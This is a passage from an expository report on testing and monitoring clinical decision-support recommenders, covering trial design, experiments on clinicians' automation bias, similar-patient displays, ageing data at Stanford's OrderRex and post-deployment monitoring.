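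Pharmacists or senior doctors should check a sample of the stored advice for dangerous recommendations. The sample has to be fairly large, because if they find none in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If they find none in 300 cases, for example, the rate could still be about 1 in 100, which would be too high for an antibiotic recommender that a hospital uses every day.

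Silent running cannot show how clinicians will respond to the advice. To learn this, a few clinicians should use the system under supervision and note why they accept or reject each recommendation. Someone should check each recommendation before it affects a patient. This stage reveals confusing displays and advice that arrives after the decision. Supervision also limits the harm if clinicians trust wrong advice, though researchers can study that risk more safely with simulated cases.

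A randomised pilot would probably have caught the main problem in Trier. If therapists choose the recommended strategy for 50% of patients without seeing the advice, a pilot needs only about 90 patients in each group, a third as many as the full trial, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. Finding no rise would have given the team a reason to rewrite the recommendations before testing whether they helped patients.

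Only a randomised trial can show fairly directly whether the system improves outcomes. Randomising patients, as in Trier, balances clinicians' skill between the groups, but clinicians can apply what they learn from one patient to another. A doctor who has seen the software recommend a narrow antibiotic ten times may start prescribing it to control patients, which hides some of the benefit. The Trier team sensibly planned to check for this by asking therapists whether they had used the Navigator's materials with control patients.

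Randomising clinicians avoids most of that spillover. Delgadillo, de Jong and Lucock (2018) did this in *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, a trial at eight National Health Service trusts in England. This design requires a larger trial, because patients of the same therapist tend to have similar outcomes. The formula used earlier for repeated decision points, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, gives the factor by which the required number of patients increases. With a therapist effect of 5%, the factor is 1.35 for eight patients per therapist and almost 3 for 40, so recruiting more therapists helps more than recruiting more patients for each one.

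There is a case for randomising whole wards or hospitals when testing antibiotic recommendations. Part of the benefit of narrower prescribing goes to future patients, who encounter fewer resistant bacteria, and a trial that randomises individuals on the same ward would not measure this benefit.

Whatever the unit, a trial needs far fewer patients if it leaves out those for whom the advice makes no difference. If only a third of patients have a clear best option, as in the early study of 618 outpatients, including everyone shrinks the average effect to a third of its size, and the trial needs nine times as many patients. The team would have to screen three people to find each suitable one, but that is still only a third as many people as the larger trial would enrol. It could also ask clinicians to write down their plan before they see the software's advice, and then randomise only the cases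 where the two differ.

The team could also test the recommendations directly by giving a random half of those patients the recommended treatment and the other half the one their clinician had planned, provided that both are acceptable. The result would show whether the software chooses better treatments than clinicians do, even if clinicians would normally ignore its recommendations. A trial of access to the software, like the one in Trier, instead tests whether installing it helps.

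Trials of advice to therapists continue. In a 2025 study protocol, Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues describe a triple-blind randomised controlled trial of a machine learning-based decision tool for internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy in Sweden. The tool predicts which patients are at risk of treatment failure so that therapists can adjust the treatment, but it does not recommend a strategy from similar past cases. The Navigator has moved beyond its trial. Eberhardt and colleagues describe one version for private practices and another for research clinics and training centres, and both still include individual treatment recommendations.

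## Antidepressant choice and how clinicians respond to wrong advice

Therapists in Trier seem to have ignored most of the software's suggestions. The opposite danger is that clinicians follow wrong advice. Researchers can't give wrong advice about real patients, so they study this by putting deliberate errors into advice about written cases, called vignettes. One of the best-known experiments is about antidepressants. Doctors choose these drugs largely by trial and error, and only about 42% to 53% of patients respond, according to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a May 2026 review.

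### Right and wrong advice about antidepressants

For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician worked through 17 cases based on five invented patients. Every patient had one condition that made some drugs a poor choice and another that was irrelevant, and had already tried an antidepressant that did not work.

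Five of the cases came without advice. In the other 12, the clinician saw a recommended drug at the top of a list of five, with a predicted chance that the patient would stay on it for at least three months. The top recommendation was right in eight cases and wrong in four. The team wrote the advice instead of using a real model, and labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that clinicians would not form a general view of the software's accuracy. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The other four drugs on the list were still reasonable.

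Five specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Clinicians scored an average of 0.36 without advice, 0.38 with right advice and 0.30 with wrong advice. Only the drop caused by wrong advice was statistically significant. Someone who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.67, far more than clinicians averaged even with right advice. Clinicians' confidence was about the same in all three conditions.

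The team also varied the explanation that came with each recommendation:

| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Placebo (a statement that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes) | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Features (four items in the patient's history behind the prediction) | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prescribing rules (such as preferring a sedating drug for insomnia) | 0.39 | 0.33 |

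When the advice was wrong, clinicians did significantly worse than their unaided score of 0.36 only with the feature explanation. However, scores did not differ significantly between explanations. The largest difference, between the feature and prescribing-rule explanations, was 0.065, with a margin of error of about 0.07. Jacobs and colleagues may be right to suggest that short, easy explanations can make overreliance worse, but the experiment is much stronger evidence that wrong advice does harm than that one explanation is worse than another.

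Some of the answers are also odd. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, about as often as someone picking at random from 24 drugs, while those with no familiarity chose it 34% of the time. The more familiar clinicians tended to rate the advice as more useful, even though they made worse choices. The team recruited people through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card. Some may have clicked through without much thought, which would make every effect look smaller. As with Watson for Oncology, the right answer was what a few specialists preferred.

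### Models biased on purpose

A larger experiment tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. They had to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without software they were right 73% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, when they saw a model's predictions:

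| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used, highlighted signs such as low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Clinicians could in principle have spotted the problem, but the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, which could be due to chance. This is a setback for regulators, who have called for explanations partly so that clinicians can catch such errors.

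Wrong predictions harmed clinicians' performance about four times as much as good predictions helped it. If a model behaved like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, then without explanations it would make clinicians worse overall once the biased share passed 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. With explanations, the break-even share rises to 33%, although that improvement is also uncertain.

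### What experiments have found since

Wrong advice can still mislead clinicians who have been trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

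Experience does more to protect clinicians from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also found that more training protected against automation bias in breast imaging, but it tested only 20 residents. In a dermatology experiment described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors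 were better at resisting wrong advice.

Explanations of AI advice have had mixed effects on performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured these effects. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) cites a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and then only to 88.5% when the software added an explanation.

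Evidence that seems to support wrong advice can be harmful. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The team did not randomise which sources looked supportive, so part of this gap may come from unsure physicians, who could be readier both to see support and to change their minds. A cohort of similar patients is also supporting evidence, and doctors may defer to it in the same way.

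A warning about the particular case seems more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's advice on six vignettes, with errors planted in the advice on three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on three language models' ratings of the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two additions, and planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. A recommender based on similar patients can produce its own warning from the number of matches and how close they are.

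### Sepsis advice from 100 similar patients

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this report's subject, because its advice came from similar patients. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The software in the study finds the 100 past cases most like the patient at that moment and divides them among 12 treatment plans, an average of about eight cases per plan. It then recommends the plan with the lowest share of patients who died in hospital.

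In an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 held-out patients, the software's recommendations scored higher overall than the doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and in patients for whom very different treatments seemed plausible. Doctors most want help with these patients. The team then gave 228 critical care physicians vignettes of complex cases and randomised the form of the advice. Five specialists had rated the possible plans for each case.

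| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated plan | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended plan | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three plans to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three plans to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice was significantly better or worse than no advice, but the single recommendation was significantly better than the list of plans to avoid. This surprised the team, which had expected less direct advice to leave doctors more room to think. Doctors moved towards the recommended plan about as much when it was poor as when it was good, which looks like automation bias. But when it was poor, they often chose a similar plan instead, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the vasopressors, and these plans were often better than the recommended one. The team added this analysis after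 collecting the data, so the result needs to be replicated.

These results are more hopeful than those of Jacobs and colleagues, but the experiment did not test the effect of citing similar patients to explain a recommendation. The screen with the single recommendation included a statement that the recommendation was based on outcomes for 100 similar patients, and no group saw the same recommendation without that statement. The figure of 100 could also mislead, because it counts the whole cohort, and the screen did not give the smaller number who had received the recommended plan.

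### The case for showing similar patients

Clinicians are used to learning from cases, and many want to see similar ones. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 review, lists similar cases among the explanations health professionals ask for, along with the features behind a prediction and how certain it is. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), 25 doctors in specialist training thought aloud while treating sepsis cases with an earlier version of the software. On difficult cases, participants preferred figures from identifiable groups of patients to a broad recommendation, and one called such figures "true data".

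Clinicians who see the cohort can also spot a wrong match. Suppose the software suggests an antidepressant for a woman with depression, but several of her matches have bipolar disorder. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, so a psychiatrist would see at once that these patients don't belong in the comparison. A list of the features behind the prediction, such as age, insomnia and a failed first drug, could look sensible without revealing the mistake.

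Developers should test whether clinicians notice when an explanation is wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a suitable method. The team secretly replaced the explanations for ten insulin doses with shuffled ones and watched how doctors' decisions changed. A developer could do the same by showing clinicians the cohort matched to a different patient.

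Examples can also show that the software is unreliable. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared example-based and feature-based explanations in two general-knowledge tasks. Each example showed whether the software had judged it correctly. People relied on the software more sensibly with examples, partly because they became suspicious when it had been wrong about both examples shown.

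Prinster and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with chest X-rays, where feature explanations worked better than examples. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* gives a convincing reason for the difference. The X-ray software showed only one similar image, while its feature explanation pointed to the relevant part of the X-ray. In the general-knowledge tasks, the features were all displayed with equal prominence, and the examples came with extra information about the software's accuracy. Neither result settles whether examples are better in general, but together they suggest that a recommender should show several past patients, along with what it would have predicted for each one and what happened.

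### The case against

A single case can persuade a doctor far more than it should. If 88 similar patients took a drug, one more bad outcome changes the success rate by about one percentage point. But a doctor who reads in that patient's record about a teacher of the same age who became suicidal on the drug may avoid it for the index patient. The software can limit this effect by showing the totals first and displaying individual records drawn at random from the cohort.

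When a screen shows two people with the same age, diagnosis and test results, the doctor may also assume that they match in ways the record doesn't cover. One may have a supportive family while the other lives alone and often forgets to take pills.

The most serious objection is that displaying the cohort accurately does not make the comparison causal. One screen in the sepsis experiment showed a recommendation to stop fluids and withdraw all vasopressors, because similar patients who had this plan were the least likely to die. Doctors usually withdraw vasopressors because a patient is recovering, so recovery may explain the low death rate. Checking all 100 records would confirm the death rate but would not remove this confounding by indication.

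Some doctors read such figures as if they came from a trial. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, one participant compared death rates with and without diuretics, which remove excess fluid, and concluded that diuretics were "the way to go". But many participants rejected the software's suggestion to give no fluids or vasopressors to two patients with low blood pressure, because they knew what low blood pressure could do to these patients. They could not have learned this from inspecting the cohort. Showing similar patients can help a clinician find bad matches and small samples, but the people who build and test the software should address confounding.

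### Letting clinicians change what counts as similar

If the software's measure of similarity doesn't suit a case, the clinician could be allowed to change it. Researchers at Google tried this with SMILY, a tool that searches for past biopsy images similar to the one under examination. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to adjust a search. Pathologists could crop the image to the part that mattered, select good matches to find more like them, or move a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grades of prostate cancer.

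The sliders work by simple arithmetic. SMILY turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, q, and similar images have similar lists. From images that pathologists have labelled, it learns a direction, V, that leads towards images with fused glands. Moving the slider to +0.5 changes the search to

q′ = q + 0.5 × V

and the software then finds the images closest to q′. About 20 labelled images were enough to learn a usable direction, so adding a concept is cheap.

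Twelve pathologists each examined six difficult prostate images, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary similar-image search. On a seven-point scale, they rated the images SMILY found as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7) and said they would be more likely to use it in practice (5.6 against 2.7). They also used SMILY's controls to investigate unexpected diagnoses. They could crop out a distracting area and search again to find out whether the software had made a mistake or they had missed something.

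Trust also rose, which is not clearly an improvement because accuracy did not change significantly. With only 36 diagnoses per tool, the study could have missed a modest change in accuracy in either direction.

Cai and colleagues warn about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Some pathologists felt reassured when each adjustment to the search brought up more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. But a search for fused glands tends to find cancers of the grade that has fused glands, whatever the patient has. One participant worried about putting too much personal interpretation into the search.

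The risk is greater for treatment. A doctor who prefers drug A could drop one matching feature, tighten another, and stop when drug A ranks first. Each new version of the cohort is another chance to get a false result. The software should therefore ask the doctor to choose the matching features before it shows any outcomes. If the doctor changes them later, it should keep every version and show whether the drugs' ranking depends on which features were chosen.

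### What the display should contain

Consider an invented woman of 41 with depression and insomnia whose first antidepressant didn't work. The software finds 160 similar patients:

| Drug | Similar patients who took it | Improved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtazapine | 88 | 46 (52%) | 42% to 62% |
| Escitalopram | 61 | 28 (46%) | 34% to 58% |
| Bupropion | 11 | 8 (73%) | 43% to 90% |

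A display that gave only percentages would rank bupropion first based on 11 patients. The display must therefore give the number of patients beside each drug as a numeral, which the Atrius diagram showed only as the thickness of a band. The doctor also needs an interval for the difference between drugs. Mirtazapine is 6 points ahead of escitalopram, but the interval runs from 10 points worse to 23 points better, so the records give little reason to prefer either. These intervals account only for chance and should be labelled as such.

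The display should also list the features on which the patients match and those on which they differ. The second list is probably more useful. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a list of what the index patient had in common with similar patients didn't visibly affect anyone's thinking, but a list of unusual features did. When it showed one patient's history of heart valve disease, four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further evidence about her heart before deciding on fluids. The list of differences should also include important facts that the software doesn't use, such as whether patients took their pills.

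Doctors can't interpret a raw distance such as 2.3. The software can instead report that the typical match is closer to the index patient than, for example, 98% of all patients in the database, and give the same figure for the most distant match it used. It can add a plain description, such as "most matches are more than ten years older".

Missing inputs can make this distance look smaller than it is. Many programs replace a missing value with the average, which makes an unusual patient look more typical and therefore closer to more patients. If nobody has recorded that the woman in the example weighs 130 kilograms, the software may assume her weight is average and find many seemingly good matches. The display should list each missing input. The software can also repeat the search with a low and a high value for that input, and warn the doctor if the ranking of the drugs changes.

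All this could overwhelm a busy doctor. In the sepsis experiment, the simplest screen led to the best decisions, and some physicians were frustrated when several options had similar support. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct information first and letting the user open the rest. A recommender's first screen should always show any warning that could reverse the advice. It could also show other serious warnings, the patient numbers and the intervals, with the matching features and individual records one click away.

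The software should decline to advise when too few similar patients took one of the drugs, when the nearest patients are too different, or when a crucial input, such as a possible contraindication, is missing. The software in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* made no recommendation about a plan that fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received. That limit is low, because if half of the patients on a plan survive, it takes nearly 100 patients on that plan to narrow the 95% confidence interval to about 10 percentage points either side.

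Strict limits on when the software gives advice can exclude many of the patients whose doctors want help. Patients for whom very different sepsis treatments seemed plausible made up 40% of the test set, and they were one of the groups in which the software lost its advantage. One doctor in the think-aloud study complained that the most promising screen "just never really provided an answer". When the software gives no advice, it should therefore show the reason and what would change the result, such as a missing blood test. It can still show how many similar patients received each treatment, but even this can influence a decision. In four cases, doctors in the study reconsidered a plan after learning that hardly any similar patients had been treated that way.

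## Stanford's hospital order recommender, ageing data and monitoring after launch

Even a well-designed display goes out of date as hospitals change how they treat patients. Some of the best measurements of how fast this happens come from Stanford University, where Jonathan Chen, a hospital physician and informatics researcher, built a recommender for orders. An order is an instruction that a doctor enters in a patient's record, such as a request for a drug, blood test or scan. In *OrderRex*, Chen, Podchiyska and Altman (2015) compared the software with the feature of online shops that shows what else buyers of a product bought.

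The software counts how many past patients had two items in their records within 24 hours of each other, where an item can be a diagnosis, a test result or an order. When a doctor admits someone with pneumonia, it lists the orders that tended to go with that diagnosis, and it updates the list as the doctor adds orders. It doesn't retrieve individual patients or compare their outcomes. In effect, the similar patients are those who share items with the current patient.

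The doctor sees two lists, "Common Orders" and "Related Orders". Invented figures for 1,000 patients with pneumonia and 19,000 others show how they differ:

| Order | Pneumonia patients who had it | Other patients who had it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 15,200 of 19,000 (80%) | 2.25 |
| Azithromycin, an antibiotic | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 190 of 19,000 (1%) | 66 |

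The common list ranks orders by the share of similar patients who had them, so the blood count comes first. The related list uses a significance test to favour orders that are unusually frequent with this diagnosis, so azithromycin comes first.

### How fast the records lost value

In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions* (2016), Chen, Goldstein and colleagues built versions of the recommender from different years' records. They tested each version on about 26,000 admissions from 2013, using the first four hours of each admission to predict the orders of the next 24 hours.

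| Records used | Patients | Top ten common suggestions that doctors ordered | Actual orders among the top ten related suggestions (rare orders count more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10,727 | 30% | 2.4% |
| 2012 | 12,503 | 37% | 13.4% |
| 2011–2012 | 21,901 | 36% | 12.9% |
| 2009–2012 | 34,812 | 35% | 12.2% |
| 2013 | 11,278 | 38% | 16.5% |

The recommender performed slightly better when built from 2012 records alone than from four years of records with nearly three times as many patients. Older data reduced performance most for the less common orders, where the 2009 version scored less than a fifth as high as the 2012 version.

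The 2013 row is only a benchmark, since no real system can learn from orders that doctors haven't placed yet. Its results are probably a little too high, because some patients must be in both the training and test groups. The two groups add up to about 26,000 people, but the hospital treated only 19,523 patients that year.

In a longer analysis of the same hospital's records, Chen's team found that a single month from 2012 predicted the 2013 orders better than all twelve months of 2009. Adding older years helped only if the software gave them less weight, with a half-life of about four months:

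weight = 0.5^(age in months / 4)

A year-old record then counts an eighth as much as a new one, and a three-year-old record about 1/500 as much. With a steady flow of patients, the effective sample size never exceeds about 12 months' worth of equally weighted records, however far back the database goes.

Some of this decay came from changes in hospitals' tests and codes more than from changes in medicine. For instance, hospitals replace one respiratory virus test with another, or start coding patients as having sepsis when they would once have coded them as having pneumonia. A table linking old names to new ones would recover part of the loss.

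The pace of change also varied between conditions, so a single half-life for a whole hospital is a crude measure. Chen and colleagues compared the ranked orders for 2009 and 2012 using an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. Chemotherapy, which follows fixed protocols, scored 0.67, and pneumonia scored 0.35. In 2009, the year of the swine flu pandemic, the typical orders for pneumonia included flu tests, isolation and the antiviral drug oseltamivir. By 2012, antibiotics dominated the list.

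Stanford's ordering habits have a half-life of four months, and they probably change faster than the effects of most treatments. A blood pressure drug works much as it did ten years ago, so a recommender that compares outcomes, like the one at Atrius Health, can often use older records. But some effects change. Suppose antibiotic A cures 80% of patients and antibiotic B cures 75%, until resistant bacteria reduce A's rate to 65%. A year later, a recommender that uses the last five years of records will calculate a 77% cure rate for A and still recommend it. It will switch to B only after a second year, when A's calculated rate falls to 74%.

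A one-year window would show the drop to 65% at the end of the first year. But if only 20 similar patients take antibiotic A each year, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points either side, which is too wide to separate A from B. The five-year window has 100 patients and a margin of about 8 points, but its estimate is out of date. A recommender could calculate both estimates and warn the doctor when they disagree. Pooling recent records from several hospitals can also make the one-year estimate more precise.

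### Popular orders and good ones

Chen's tests measured how well the software predicted doctors' orders. Chen and colleagues say that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the orders were good, and they cite estimates that doctors follow evidence-based guidelines only 20% to 80% of the time. If 40% of patients get the drug that a guideline recommends and 60% get an older one, the list that ranks orders by how common they are will put the older drug first.

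Recent habits aren't necessarily better than old ones either. In 2009, Stanford's typical orders for joint pain included tests for the cause of arthritis. By 2012, they included an intravenous opioid and the laxatives that patients on opioids tend to need. A change in the mix of patients may explain part of this, but American doctors were also overprescribing opioids at the time. Training the software on the 2012 records would help it predict orders in 2013, but could also spread the habit of overprescribing.

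Chen's team also compared the software with order sets, checklists of orders that hospital experts write for a particular condition. Even with records from 2009, the software predicted doctors' orders better. The comparison is slightly unfair to order sets, because one of their purposes is to change what doctors do. If doctors are ignoring a guideline, a good order set should match their current practice poorly. *ClinicNet*, a later Stanford project, replaced the counts with neural networks but still trained them to predict doctors' orders, so it has the same limitation.

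Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, a plain-language summary of the project, asks whether past practice reflects "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". It defends the software by arguing that the alternative is a doctor who relies on individual experience. This is a good argument for routine orders that a tired doctor might forget, such as an anti-nausea drug with chemotherapy, but it is weaker for choosing between two treatments, because thousands of doctors can make the same mistake.

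### What physicians did with the suggestions

In *OrderRex clinical user testing*, Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) asked 43 physicians to treat five simulated patients, whose problems included bacterial meningitis and a blood clot in the lungs. The patients improved or deteriorated depending on the orders. Each physician had the recommender for three randomly chosen cases and could search for orders by hand in all five. Four physicians on the research team agreed on a score for each order, from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). An order placed at the same stage of a case earned the same score whoever placed it, so the graders could not favour orders placed with or without the recommender.

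| Median per case | Without the recommender | With the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per order | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Number of orders | 15 | 16 |
| Total score | 82 | 91 |
| Mouse clicks | 56 | 49 |
| Minutes | 5.7 | 6.4 |

The recommender had no detectable effect on the quality of individual orders. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the average score per order was 0.11 points lower with the recommender (95% confidence interval 0.41 lower to 0.20 higher). The total score rose significantly, but so did the number of orders. Because most orders scored above zero, placing more of them raises the total even if the patient doesn't need them. Kumar and colleagues warn that one extra order per case could be expensive across a health system.

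The physicians liked the software and used it in 127 of the 129 cases where it was available. But its suggestions came from records that ended in 2014, and the experiment ran from October 2018 to December 2019. With a four-month half-life, even the newest of those records would have had almost no weight by then. The old data probably did little harm here because the five emergencies have well-established treatments. The lesson for hospitals monitoring such software is that doctors may keep accepting its suggestions long after the data behind them are out of date.

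### Detecting dataset shift

Dataset shift can come from changes in patients and diseases as well as in doctors' habits. Kidney injury became rarer during the study by Davis and colleagues that Challen and colleagues cite. Suppose a model was trained when 10% of patients developed kidney injury, and the rate has since halved for every type of patient. The model still ranks patients correctly, but every risk it predicts is now double the true one. If it raises an alarm for 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 90 of those alarms are now false, up from 80. For a recommender, shifts that affect only one drug, like the resistance to antibiotic A, are the most dangerous because they can reverse the ranking of drugs.

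Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. They propose separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. Separate tests make sense because either problem can occur without the other. A new clinic may bring in younger patients for whom the predictions are just as accurate. Bacteria can also become resistant, making the predictions less accurate, without any change in how patients look on admission.

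### Predictions that change the outcome

Software can also alter the outcomes it predicts. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it treats only the patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

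| Tumour | Alive at six months if the hospital treats everyone | Alive at six months if it treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All patients | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months. The model's discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would think the model had improved.

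Checking calibration would reveal a problem in this case, since the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survived. But calibration can also get worse because a model is helping patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. Staff follow up the high-risk patients, who then stay well, which makes the predictions wrong. A hospital that judged this model by its accuracy might withdraw it even though it was helping patients.

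van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a striking result for a simplified setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after launch, it has not changed treatment for anyone whose outcome depends on it. However, they are concerned with models that predict an outcome without specifying the treatment. A recommender that predicts how patients will do on drug A can stay well calibrated when more of them take drug A. Calibration for each drug is therefore worth monitoring, although it cannot show whether another drug would have worked better.

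### Retraining on records that the software has shaped

Retraining the software on recent records can address ageing data, but after launch those records partly reflect the software's own advice. Suppose that doctors give 51% of patients antibiotic A and the rest an equally good antibiotic B. The software lists A first, and a fifth of the doctors who would have chosen B switch to A, which raises A's share to 61%. If that becomes the usual share and the same fraction switches after each yearly retraining, A's share rises to 69% and then 75%, without any evidence that A is better. Habits could spread quickly this way at a teaching hospital such as Stanford, where 29% to 41% of the clinicians who placed orders each year had not done so the year before.

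Retraining can also make useful software worse. For example, suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results die without warnings to their doctors. A model's warnings help doctors save ten of those 40, so the new records contain only 30 deaths per 100 patients. After retraining on these records, the model rates the pattern as a 30% risk. If it warns only above 35%, it stops warning about these patients, and deaths return to 40 per 100.

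Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this with intensive care records in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). In one simulation, the model's warnings saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, its discrimination fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors who did not trigger it fell from 44% to 27%.

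The simulation may overstate the damage because it also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly judged to be safe would die of neglect. If about 10% of patients die, this assumption changes roughly as many records as the saved lives do, and deaths among patients who look healthy are especially hard to predict. But in another of the team's simulations, a model that prevented kidney injuries made it harder to build a later model for predicting deaths, because many deaths had followed kidney injuries. A hospital could easily miss this kind of interaction, so it has to keep track of all its predictive software together.

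*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated self-fulfilling feedback, in which doctors give up on patients who the model wrongly predicts will die. False alarms increased with each update, while discrimination stayed about the same. Refitting the model on all the records was one of the best options and refitting it on the past year alone was one of the worst, whereas the Stanford results favour recent records. Repeatedly updating the model worked much better than leaving it unchanged when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. The damage was much smaller when doctors were sceptical of the predictions.

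A hospital can partly escape this dilemma by recording what the software displayed at each decision point and whether the doctor followed it. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model this information, and also tried leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction. Both helped, but neither fully restored performance. Leaving out patients can also bias the remaining data, since doctors choose which predictions to act on. A better way to get clean data is to withhold the advice at a random sample of decision points, say 10%, while the software still makes its predictions. These records are recent and the advice has not directly influenced them, although doctors may still apply what they learned from advice on other patients.

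### What to monitor

A monitoring plan for a treatment recommender should cover at least the following:

| What to monitor | What to measure | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing values, units and codes, every day | Creatinine is missing for 15% of patients instead of 2% |
| Distance to the nearest patients | How close the typical match is, and how many index patients have too few | The share without an adequate cohort doubles after a new clinic opens |
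| Acceptance and overrides | How often clinicians follow the advice, and their reasons for rejecting it | Doctors suddenly start rejecting one drug |
| Outcomes against predictions | Success on each drug after full follow-up | 58 successes where the software predicted 70 |
| Subgroups | All of these figures by age, sex, ethnicity, language and clinic | One group accounts for most of the shortfall |
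| Harms | Serious side effects, emergency admissions, deaths and near misses | A patient bleeds after the software missed a contraindication |

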